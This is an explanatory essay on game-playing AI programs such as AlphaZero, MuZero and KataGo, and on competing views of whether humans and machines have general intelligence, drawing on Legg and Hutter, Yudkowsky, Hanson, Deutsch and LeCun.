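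*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo. AlphaZero started with only the rules, whereas AlphaGo was trained on human games. AlphaZero's neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers that turns a position into two outputs. The first is a probability for each move, which indicates how promising the move seems before the program looks ahead. The second is an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

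The search uses both outputs. Each time it explores a line, it starts with the move that has the highest value of

Q + P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here Q is the average estimate from the lines already explored through that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of lines explored from the position so far, and n is the number that went through this move. The full version also multiplies the second term by a constant. Suppose the search has explored 100 lines. The first move has a probability of 0.6, an average of 0.10 and 80 lines, so its value is about 0.17. The second has a probability of 0.1 and an average of 0.05, but only 4 lines have gone through it, so its value is 0.25. The search therefore tries the second move next. If four more lines leave its average unchanged, its value falls to about 0.16 and the search returns to the first move.

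At the start of training, the network's numbers are random, and so is its play. AlphaZero plays against itself, searching before every move. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search explored most, and its estimates towards the actual result. If the network gave a move 20% and the search spent 70% of its lines on it, the network will give that move a higher probability next time. Better probabilities make the next search more accurate, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

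AlphaZero learned chess in about nine hours by playing 44 million games against itself on thousands of specialised chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, winning 28 and drawing 72. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had too little memory and an unsuitable time limit. DeepMind responded in 2018 with a 1,000-game match under better conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

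AlphaZero reached this level by examining about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. AlphaZero's rate was closer to a human player's than Deep Blue's was, but still far above two positions per second.

### MuZero's learned rules

AlphaZero could search only because its software contained the rules of the game, which it used to work out the exact position each possible move would lead to. Such rules are easy to write for chess, harder for a video game, and practically impossible for an everyday setting such as a kitchen. Learning methods that didn't look ahead played video games well, but *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) notes that they were far behind the best programs in chess and Go. The paper introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of the game and uses it to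 search for moves.

One part of MuZero's network turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers. For each action MuZero considers, a second part produces the next hidden state and predicts the immediate reward, such as points scored. A third part predicts which actions are promising from there and how well the game will end. Training compares these predictions with what happened in real play and with the results of the search. The hidden state needs to keep only what helps predict rewards, outcomes and good moves, so it doesn't have to look like a board.

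MuZero therefore had a world model that no programmer had written. It matched or slightly exceeded AlphaZero in chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, and set new records across a standard collection of 57 Atari video games. The game software still listed the legal moves in the actual position, but not in the later positions MuZero considered during its search.

### A separate network for each game

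DeepMind trained a new AlphaZero network for each of three games and a new MuZero network for each Atari game, starting from random weights each time. The training method produced strong players in many games with few changes, but each player could play only the game it was trained on. The chess network could not take a Go position as input, because it was built for a board of 8 by 8 squares and Go has 19 by 19 points, and its only outputs were chess moves.

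People also have to practise each game, so perhaps a person should be compared with the training method and its computers rather than with a single trained network. By that count, AlphaZero learned three games and MuZero sixty. But AlphaZero repeated the whole training process for each game and transferred nothing between them, whereas a chess player who takes up shogi already knows why it pays to protect a king and to look for a move that makes two threats at once. AlphaZero's shogi network began with random moves and needed 24 million games, and the 44 million games of chess contributed nothing to it.

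Building a game program now took much less human work than building Deep Blue had. Engineers still had to supply the rules, choose a way to encode the board and pay for the computing, but they no longer had to collect knowledge about pieces such as rooks. Watson's move into medicine, by comparison, required new content, new programs and new methods. After MuZero, the need for hand-written expertise could no longer easily explain why game programs were narrow.

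### Programs that accept the rules of any game

Researchers in general game playing wanted a single program that could play many games. *General Game Playing* (Genesereth, Love and Pell, 2005) describes a competition whose entrants do not know the games in advance. Shortly before a match, the organisers send each program the rules in a formal language. The rules specify the starting position, the legal moves, the effect of each move, when the game ends and what each outcome is worth. The program then has a few minutes to prepare and must play without help from its programmers.

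CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won the competition in 2007 and 2008 with Monte Carlo tree search. This method uses random trial games, which suit this task because a program needs only the rules to play them and count the wins. CadiaPlayer can start on an unfamiliar game within minutes, which neither Deep Blue nor a trained AlphaZero network can do.

A specialised chess program would have easily beaten any of these general game-playing programs. They had to infer the legal moves from the written rules, which is far slower than using a chip designed for chess. Random games are also a poor guide in chess, because a player who moves at random will often fail to take an undefended queen. Goldwaser and Thielscher (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing*, adapted AlphaZero's training to games written in the competition's language, and their system did better than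 the usual search methods in several of them. But it had to train on each game first, so it lost some of the ability to play a new game immediately.

| Program | Source of the rules | Source of its judgement of positions | What one finished program can play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | engineers | engineers and grandmasters | chess |
| AlphaZero | engineers | self-play | the game it trained on |
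| MuZero | mostly learned from play | learned from play | the game it trained on |
| CadiaPlayer | organisers, before each match | mainly random trial games | any game in the rule language |

CadiaPlayer could follow a rule it had first been given that day, which Watson could not do with "Decode the Postal Codes", but someone had to write the rule out completely in a formal language. People can learn a card game from a friend's explanation over dinner, even if she leaves out many of the rules and corrects herself later. Of the four programs, CadiaPlayer has the best claim to cross-domain ability, but its domains were all games with complete rules.

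### Breakout with a higher paddle

A high score may overstate how well a program has learned its game. Kansky and colleagues tested this in *Schema Networks* (2017) with Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They trained A3C, a widely used learning program without lookahead, on the ordinary game, then had it play altered versions without further training. One version had a slightly higher paddle, another had an unbreakable wall in the middle, and another had no bricks and required the player to keep several balls in the air.

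A3C did very badly on the altered versions. With the higher paddle, its average score was close to zero, though a person who had learned the original would probably barely notice the change. The researchers' own program, the Schema Network, kept most of its skill. It planned using small rules of cause and effect that it had learned about objects, such as that a ball bounces when it touches a wall, which remains true when the wall is in a new place.

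Other software identified the objects on the screen for the Schema Network, which gave it a large advantage. The researchers partly controlled for this by giving the same information to a second version of A3C, which also did poorly. The result does not necessarily apply to MuZero, because A3C had no model to plan with. But MuZero learned its model from a single version of each game, and its training did not reward it for correctly predicting what would happen in a different version.

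In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposed an explanation for such failures, comparing the deep learning systems of the time to a table of stored situations. The program finds the stored situation most like the present one and acts accordingly. With enough stored situations, it can score very high on any video game that allows unlimited practice. But more practice on the same game only fills in the table and does little to help with situations outside it.

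### The circular groups that beat KataGo

Go provides striking evidence of this kind of gap, because the rules stayed the same and only the opponent was unusual. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, a free program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero and far stronger than any human. They kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program used KataGo's network in its search to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about a seventh of the computing used to train KataGo.

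The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat it. It led KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo's network rated the ring as safe until the stones could no longer be saved. Deeper search helped, but the attacker still won 72% of the time when KataGo explored ten million lines per move.

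Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. He then beat a KataGo program in 14 of 15 games without computer help during play, so the attack did not work only through a numerical quirk that a person could not reproduce.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested that defence and two others. New attackers trained against each defended program won 91% of games against the version with the added positions, 81% against one that had been through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against one with a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same idea.

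The attackers trained over millions of games to exploit the habits of a KataGo network that could not change in response. No human champion has faced such an opponent, and people might also turn out to have gaps under those conditions. But a champion would learn from her first few defeats. She would see that her ring of stones had been captured, work out why, and watch for it in the next game. KataGo's network stayed the same during a match, so the trick kept working until its developers retrained it.

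### Why chess seemed to require general intelligence

Decades before any of these programs, some leading researchers expected a champion chess program to be capable of much more than chess. MIRI's *What is AGI?* quotes Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, and his co-authors, who in 1958 called chess "the intellectual game par excellence". They thought anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In 1976, the mathematician I.J. Good still wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of an ultra-intelligent machine.

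There was good reason to think that a machine that played chess well would have abilities useful in almost every domain. Newell (1972) listed what psychologists already knew about people who play chess. They reason, search, plan and evaluate. They rely on complex perception and memory, redefine the situation when they are stuck, and learn in several ways, including from books. If chess requires these abilities, a machine that plays it well must have them.

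Chollet argued that skill at chess is good evidence of general intelligence in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would have served for many other things. A machine can acquire the same skill without such general abilities. According to Chollet, a program's makers can produce skill at one task by giving the program unlimited prior knowledge, such as Deep Blue's 8,000 features, or unlimited practice, such as AlphaZero's 44 million games.

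In 1958, Newell and his co-authors also suggested that there might be a device that played excellent chess but worked quite differently from human thinking, as a wheel works differently from a leg. Such a device could succeed without explaining anything about human thought. They saw nothing of the kind in sight, but they underestimated how likely it was, since Deep Blue turned out to be such a device.

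Chollet, a little unfairly, treats Newell's later paper as an example of the assumption that solving chess would require general abilities. In 1972, Newell proposed that psychologists study how people learn and play chess so that their scattered experiments would fit together. He said that another complex task would do as well, and conceded that "no task is universal". He wanted a detailed account of the human player, which a program that won by examining 126 million positions per second would not have provided.

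Some people, including the writer Pamela McCorduck, have complained that whenever a computer learned to do something, such as playing good checkers, critics said it wasn't real thinking. The complaint is partly fair, since few people before 1997 had said publicly that a champion chess program would prove nothing. Chollet replied that the complaint confuses the intelligence of the engineers, who could have solved many other problems, with the program they produced. Deep Blue supports his argument, because its engineers could move on to other work after the 1997 match and the program could not.

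He also claimed that what researchers learned from Deep Blue carried over only to similar board games. This is true of the program itself, but too strong for game research as a whole. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* lists logistics and chemical synthesis among the practical uses of planning algorithms based on lookahead search. In those cases, people recognised that planning a delivery route or a series of chemical reactions resembles choosing moves in a game, and rebuilt the method for the new problem.

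## The view that humans have one general capacity

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser hold that people use a single capacity in almost everything they do. On this view, a person takes the same steps in any new domain. They learn how it works, predict the results of different actions, and search among possible plans for one that reaches the goal. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also attribute discoveries that connect domains to this capacity. For example, somebody had to notice that routing trucks and moving chess pieces are the same kind of problem before anyone could use lookahead search for delivery routes.

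A tenant who wants his deposit back reads the lease, guesses that the landlord will ignore a polite letter but answer one that cites the law, and decides to try citing the law before going to court. When he later takes up baking, he learns that very hot water kills yeast, predicts that dough made with water straight from the kettle won't rise, and lets the water cool first. The facts are different, but in both cases he uses them to predict what his actions will lead to and chooses accordingly.

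Learning a model, making predictions and searching are not enough to explain human breadth, because MuZero did all three and was still narrow. The three operations must also draw on one shared store of knowledge, so that a person can use what she learns in one domain when she plans in another. The plan to telephone Lee Sedol at night, for example, combines facts about telephones, sleep and Go in a single search. MuZero used a separate network for each Atari game, so it could not combine what it learned from two of them.

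### Lawful worlds and large searches

No learner can do well in every possible world, a limit that the no-free-lunch theorems make precise. Yudkowsky accepted this limit and gave two reasons why people still do well in so many domains. The first is their prior, meaning what they expect before they see any evidence. He described the human domain as "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes", rather than the savanna where humans evolved. Most possible universes, he wrote, are featureless baths of heat in which there would be nothing to learn. People expect the same causes to keep having the same effects, which is useful in orbit as well as in a kitchen.

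Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives an example of such a prior. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well, but gives 58 next. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, a preference known as Occam's razor.

Yudkowsky's second reason is that people can reason about many options at once. Suppose a dam-builder can choose among ten materials, ten heights, ten thicknesses and ten shapes, which makes 10,000 designs. A method that has to build each dam to test it, as evolution does, may need thousands of attempts. A person who knows that straw leaks can discard all 1,000 straw dams without building any. If she can also judge material, height, thickness and shape separately, she has only 40 options to consider. Yudkowsky cites the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that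 one hour of a graduate student's work can achieve what a billion years of evolution could not.

The second reason depends on the first, because people can safely discard every straw dam at once only if straw behaves the same way in all of them. But such shortcuts do not by themselves require a general capacity. Alpha-beta pruning also skips most lines of play, using a rule that programmers wrote for one type of game. Yudkowsky's argument depends on people finding the shortcuts themselves, in domains new to them.

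### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter tried to express this kind of generality in a formula. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent has to work out the goal from its rewards, as a dog does with treats.

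The agent's score is a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = sum over environments of 2^(−K) × expected total reward

K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K, because a short program can print it, while a long random string has a large one. The total reward in any environment is at most 1, and each extra bit of K halves the environment's weight. The measure therefore favours agents that expect simple patterns. Some such weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally.

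The table compares a narrow agent, which plays perfect chess and does badly at everything else, with a broad agent, which learns simple patterns but can't play chess. The values are invented, and chess would really need far more than 15 bits.

| Environment | K | Weight | Narrow agent's reward | Broad agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
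| Switching buttons each turn pays | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A climb pays only on the way down | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Chess | 15 | 0.00003 | 1 | 0 |

The narrow agent scores about 0.022 and the broad one about 0.184. Perfect chess contributes only 0.00003 to the total.

Legg and Hutter reach the same verdict on Deep Blue. They compare it with a very simple learner that records which rewards followed which actions and usually repeats the best one. This learner would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it scores higher because it picks up regularities in a great many environments. A version that remembers two steps back scores higher still, because it can discover that switching buttons brings a reward. One that also plans two steps ahead does even better, because it will climb a playground slide for the ride down. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier,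 scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

Learning, memory and planning therefore raise an agent's score on the measure wherever they are useful. The measure also fits the contrast between people and Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers rebuilt it.

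Legg and Hutter were much less sure how a person would score overall. They suggested that people should do well in very simple environments but might not score that much higher overall than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is devoted to processing sensory input. Their formula gives a precise meaning to "one general capacity", but experiments are needed to find out whether humans have one.

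Legg and Hutter also disagree with Yudkowsky about dividing by resources when measuring intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency as a separate and important goal for AI research. Their measure is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, places AI systems on a continuum of machine intelligence with an ideal agent of this kind at the far end.

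### K and the choice of reference machine

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Proving that a description is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those keep running with no general way to tell whether they will stop. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind, although they can only check for some regularities. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

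For a practical test, Legg and Hutter proposed trying an agent in a large sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that is computable because it also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem of building such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They described the original measure as computable only asymptotically, which means a calculation can approach the true value, but nobody can tell how close it has come. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. The finite sum is easy to calculate, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, which brings back the problem with adding up bits across domains.

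A more serious objection concerns the reference machine, the computer on which program length is measured. One could build a machine on which the one-bit program "0" means chess, and "1" followed by any program for the original machine runs that program as before. Chess now has a K of 1 and a weight of one half. The other three environments in the table each need one more bit, which halves their weights. The narrow agent's score rises to about 0.51 and the broad agent's falls to about 0.09.

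Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this can happen to any agent a computer could run. For an agent that always presses the left button, they construct a prior that gives most of the weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent presses left, but gives no further reward once it does anything else. By this standard, the button-presser scores close to the maximum, while AIXI, using its ordinary prior, scores close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) repeats the objection and traces the problem to treating intelligence as a property of software alone, even though what software does depends on the machine that interprets it.

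The choice of machine matters less for pure prediction than for action. Changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, and a predictor that starts with a strange prior makes a limited number of extra mistakes before the data correct it. An agent may never be corrected, because if it believes that pressing the right button leads to disaster, it will never press it or find out that it was wrong.

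Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that rankings can change with the machine. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple, and suggested limiting its complexity, which would rule out a machine with chess built in. But someone has to decide what counts as simple. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that if the machine must be easy to simulate on another machine, someone still has to choose that other machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

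These objections barely affect the comparison with Deep Blue, which loses unless someone chooses a machine that favours chess. They matter a great deal in closer comparisons, such as a person against a modern learning program. The measure also covers many environments that nobody will ever encounter. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI, unlike Google's self-driving system, starts with no knowledge of our world. The Google system would do worse than AIXI at tasks other than driving. Yudkowsky's description of the human domain avoids part of this problem by limiting the claim to orderly worlds like ours, though he did not specify the prior that would make it exact.

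### Why general agents need a world model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an intelligent agent can react to it without building a representation of it. If he was right, prediction is not essential to a general capacity. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that under certain assumptions an agent that can reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model.

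Their environments have a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, and the chance that an action will lead from one state to another never changes. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then the charging dock", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps, n, is the goal's depth. The agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible chance by no more than a fraction δ. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

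A world model here is a list of the probabilities P that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. The theorem states that the agent's choices determine such a list, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an action that succeeds half the time and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when the agent can handle goals with 11 steps. This bound falls to 0.075 for 101 steps and 0.0075 for 10,001. An agent that can handle long goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails. The guarantee is weak for rare events, because an error of 0.01 matters little for a probability of 0.5 but is ten times a probability of 0.001.

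The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. An experimenter tells the robot to push the door ten times and lets it choose between two goals, opening the door at most six times or opening it more than six times. The second goal has a 65% chance of success, so a competent robot chooses it. If the experimenter raises the limit to seven, the first goal becomes more likely, at 62%, and the robot switches to it. The experimenter can infer from this switch that a push opens the door about 70% of the time. The robot can choose well at every limit only if whatever produces its choices contains information about the door.

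A second theorem covers agents that only pursue goals they can reach with their next action. Such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything useful about the probabilities, so it doesn't need a world model.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The reconstructed model was still accurate on average, and its error fell as agents became able to handle longer goals, at about the rate in the formula. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the proof to agents that act partly at random and to environments they see only in part. It also showed that the agent needs to handle far fewer kinds of goal than the original theorem required.

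The theorem doesn't apply directly to Watson, which could not accept new goals. But answering a clue is close to a one-step task, and the result for one-step agents suggests how Watson could answer so many clues without a model of the things they described. Its bets affected the rest of the match, and IBM gave it a model of the game for placing them. To get a swimmer out of a lake, a system like Watson would have needed information about how water, ropes and tired people respond to actions, which no improvement in matching clues to passages could have replaced.

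The proof shows that the agent contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan or that the model covers more than one domain. A program that could reach any position a chess player asked for would contain an accurate model of chess but of nothing else. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a model needs to capture only what matters for its purpose.

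Richens and colleagues distinguish new goals in a familiar environment from new environments, and argue that the latter demand strictly more knowledge, including which things cause which. Someone who knows only that a low barometer and rain go together can predict one from the other as long as nothing changes. To predict the weather after a child pushes the needle down, that person must also know that the weather moves the needle and not the reverse. The theorem therefore supports the part of the one-capacity view that concerns prediction. It does not settle whether a single learner acquires the whole model or many specialised parts each contain a piece of it.

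### Muehlhauser's Kludge AI

If many specialised parts could produce general ability, engineers might get a general system by joining enough narrow programs together. In a 2013 essay for MIRI, Muehlhauser imagined a team combining the best narrow programs into a "Kludge AI", which would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Google's head of research, Alfred Spector, had recently suggested something similar in an interview. He expected systems to become intelligent if engineers combined Google's store of facts, language software and neural networks, with people continually giving feedback.

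Muehlhauser admitted that the Kludge AI would resemble most people in being bad or mediocre at most tasks and much better than average at only a few. Its abilities would probably also correlate with one another, as human abilities do (psychologists call the common element the g factor), because extra hardware would improve many of its programs at once. But he denied that it would have general intelligence, since it would not necessarily be able to solve unfamiliar problems or transfer what it learned in one domain to another.

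Suppose the Kludge AI contains a Go program, a telephone dialler and a medical database that covers sleep. It has all the facts needed for the plan to wake Lee Sedol, but the Go program can consider only Go moves, and the dialler only calls the numbers it receives. A programmer could connect them for this plan. With a thousand programs, however, there are nearly half a million pairs to connect, and many plans need three or more programs. In 2007, Legg and Hutter described a similar machine, a collection of algorithms for the usual kinds of IQ question. They wrote that it might get a respectable IQ score but be next to useless for anything else.

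Their own measure allows for such a machine, however. It depends only on whether an agent succeeds across a huge range of environments, not on whether it uses a clever algorithm or looks up answers in an absurdly large table. A Kludge AI with enough programs would count as intelligent, but any realistic one would fail because it would have programs for only a small fraction of the environments.

*Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by Eric Drexler for the Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as a collection of services and equates general intelligence with a general ability to develop new capabilities. By that standard, a collection of programs becomes general when it can produce any service it lacks. Defenders of a single capacity can accept this but will add that the generality then comes from the part that develops new services. Watson's move into medicine fits their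 account, because its engineers did that development.

### Hanson's many tools

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any such master tool exists. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. They mainly debated whether one AI system could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. The answer depends partly on generality, because a team that found the one missing general tool might gain an enormous advantage.

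Hanson based his case on experience with software. Programmers have had simple and powerful tools for decades, but they still solve most problems with complicated combinations of them, and their main difficulty is usually managing the complexity. He inferred that a system's overall design matters much less than its many details. An AI able to do most jobs would then need a great many tools and much knowledge, which many teams would build up gradually. An example in Muehlhauser's essay fits Hanson's view quite well. A researcher in the 1960s might have thought that a self-driving car would require general intelligence, but Google got its car to work partly by mapping almost every American road in detail beforehand.

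Yudkowsky's answer drew on human evolution. He discusses what separated humans from chimpanzees in a 2013 technical report, which is included in the book that collects his and Hanson's posts. The two lineages split several million years ago, a short time for evolution, and the human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's but built on much the same plan. Evolution did not have time to add a separate tool for each of the thousands of things that people do and chimpanzees don't, and it could not have prepared anyone for calculus or space travel. A small number of changes must have improved something that helps with all of these activities.

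This is a good argument against thousands of inborn tools. It is weaker against tools that people acquire, since a child also picks up much of what earlier generations worked out, and a chimpanzee does not. Hanson's point about knowledge is also compatible with a single capacity. A surgeon has learned a huge number of facts and habits that are of little use outside surgery, and one learning process could have produced all of them. Hanson would then be right about what a competent adult has, and Yudkowsky about how she got it. They would still disagree about machines, where it matters a great deal whether engineers have to build each tool by hand.

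Later events have not settled the matter. Yudkowsky saw strong support for his side in AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that mastered Go without studying human games, but Hanson disagreed. The rules of Go are short and complete, so a program can generate all the experience it needs by playing against itself. It could not learn plumbing this way. A reader commenting on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score both men's predictions, recalled Hanson's view as implying that deep learning could not work, because each skill would need its own engineering. However, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as better than its predecessor in a hundred small ways, which sounds more like Hanson's picture of progress. But the number of improvements doesn't tell us whether each one helped with a single task or with all of them.

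### Deutsch's explanations

The physicist David Deutsch also believes that people have one general capacity. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that it is the ability to create explanations, which are accounts of what exists and why it behaves as it does. He considers an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still accounting for what it explains. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves for her daughter, but a different goddess with a different grief would account for the cold equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis can't be swapped for something else in this way. It also implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter, whereas the myth implies that both have winter at the same time.

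Deutsch calls people "universal explainers". He thinks they can understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory, and that they can add to their memory with paper and computers. He regards this universality as something a system either has or lacks, so he would not expect a Kludge AI to get closer to it by adding programs. A bee has only a procedure for making cells, but a person who puts a honeycomb inside a dam has understood why the shape is strong, and that understanding applies equally to aircraft panels and cardboard.

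Deutsch also rejects the idea that intelligence consists of extending patterns from past experience. In a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he recalled seeing thousands of dates in which the year began with 19. He was not surprised when the year 2000 arrived, because he knew how calendars work. The example is effective against a learner that expects only more of the same, but less so against AIXI, because the shortest program that prints the dates is one that counts years, and it would also go from 1999 to 2000. Deutsch's deeper disagreement with Legg and Hutter is about where hypotheses come from. AIXI has every computable hypothesis from the start and only has to weigh them, whereas people have to think of theirs.

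However, explanations account for only part of what humans can do. Most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright, and cooks made good bread for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. Deutsch's standard is also hard to apply to a machine. If a program produces a good explanation, a judge has to decide whether the program created it or assembled it from existing writing, and teachers have the same difficulty with students' essays.

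## The view that human ability is itself specialised

Deutsch and Yudkowsky both assume that people can do an enormous range of things, and try to explain why. Some AI researchers dispute that assumption. When people write school exams, IQ tests and job descriptions, they leave out tasks that nobody could do. Someone who did well on all of them would have covered the range of human tasks, which may be a tiny part of all possible tasks. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) compares researchers who look for intelligence only within that range to a drunk who searches for his keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there.

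### Tasks that no person can learn

Many writers define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine's ability to learn any intellectual task that a person can. Yampolskiy thinks this definition requires too little. He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. By that standard, humans are not general if some machine can learn even one task that no human can.

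He lists several tasks that narrow programs could do by 2020, such as estimating a speaker's face from a voice recording, working out a password from the sound of typing, and predicting from a retinal image whether someone smokes. He also quotes Chollet on human weaknesses that are easier to notice. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next.

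Yampolskiy takes an example from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun imagines a device that scrambles their order in a baby, once and permanently. All the information still reaches the brain, but signals from neighbouring points in the eye no longer arrive next to each other. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

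Nobody has tried this, but his reasoning is plausible, because the visual part of the brain mostly compares signals from nearby points. A neural network that treats all its inputs alike, by contrast, would learn just as well from scrambled pictures as from normal ones. Human vision therefore depends on a prior built into the brain's wiring, and people don't notice it because neighbouring points in the eye tend to show parts of the same thing.

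These examples show that people are not universal learners, but no physical system could meet Yampolskiy's standard. A system that answers a yes/no question about things with 40 yes/no features has to store the answer for each combination of features separately if the answers follow no pattern. This takes about 1.1 trillion bits, or 137 gigabytes. With 100 features, it takes about 10³⁰ bits, far more than all the computers in the world can hold. A standard that people, rats and Deep Blue all fail cannot explain the differences between them. Yampolskiy also describes agents with "limited domain generality", which are general within some set of domains, and he puts people in this group. Muehlhauser's comparison with Watson requires only this limited generality.

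### Magnus Carlsen and the $30 chess computer

In December 2025 LeCun publicly argued with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only think of themselves as general. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they cannot remember and search enough lines of play.

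Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he described the brain as an approximation of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and argued that such a system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong conclusion from chess. Hassabis found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

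In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, LeCun and three co-authors (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026) deny that humans are general in either of two senses. Some people call humans general because an educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as plan, move about and reason abstractly. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that such an adult would fail if asked to play chess like a grandmaster. Other people call humans general because a person can specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing. The paper's counterexample is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. It argues that he is good at chess only in comparison with other people, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. LeCun made the same point in an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), using the example of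 a $30 gadget that beats its owner at chess.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people are extremely adaptable, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. They say people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

The Carlsen example shows how well people play chess, not how many things they can learn. The $30 gadget plays better than its owner but can do nothing else. Chess also fits poorly with the claim about evolution, because no human ancestor had to play it, yet a child can learn the rules in an afternoon. Chess probably does draw on abilities that evolved, such as recognising patterns and anticipating an opponent. But then the range of tasks that people evolved to address includes everything they can do by combining those abilities, and that range is not obviously small.

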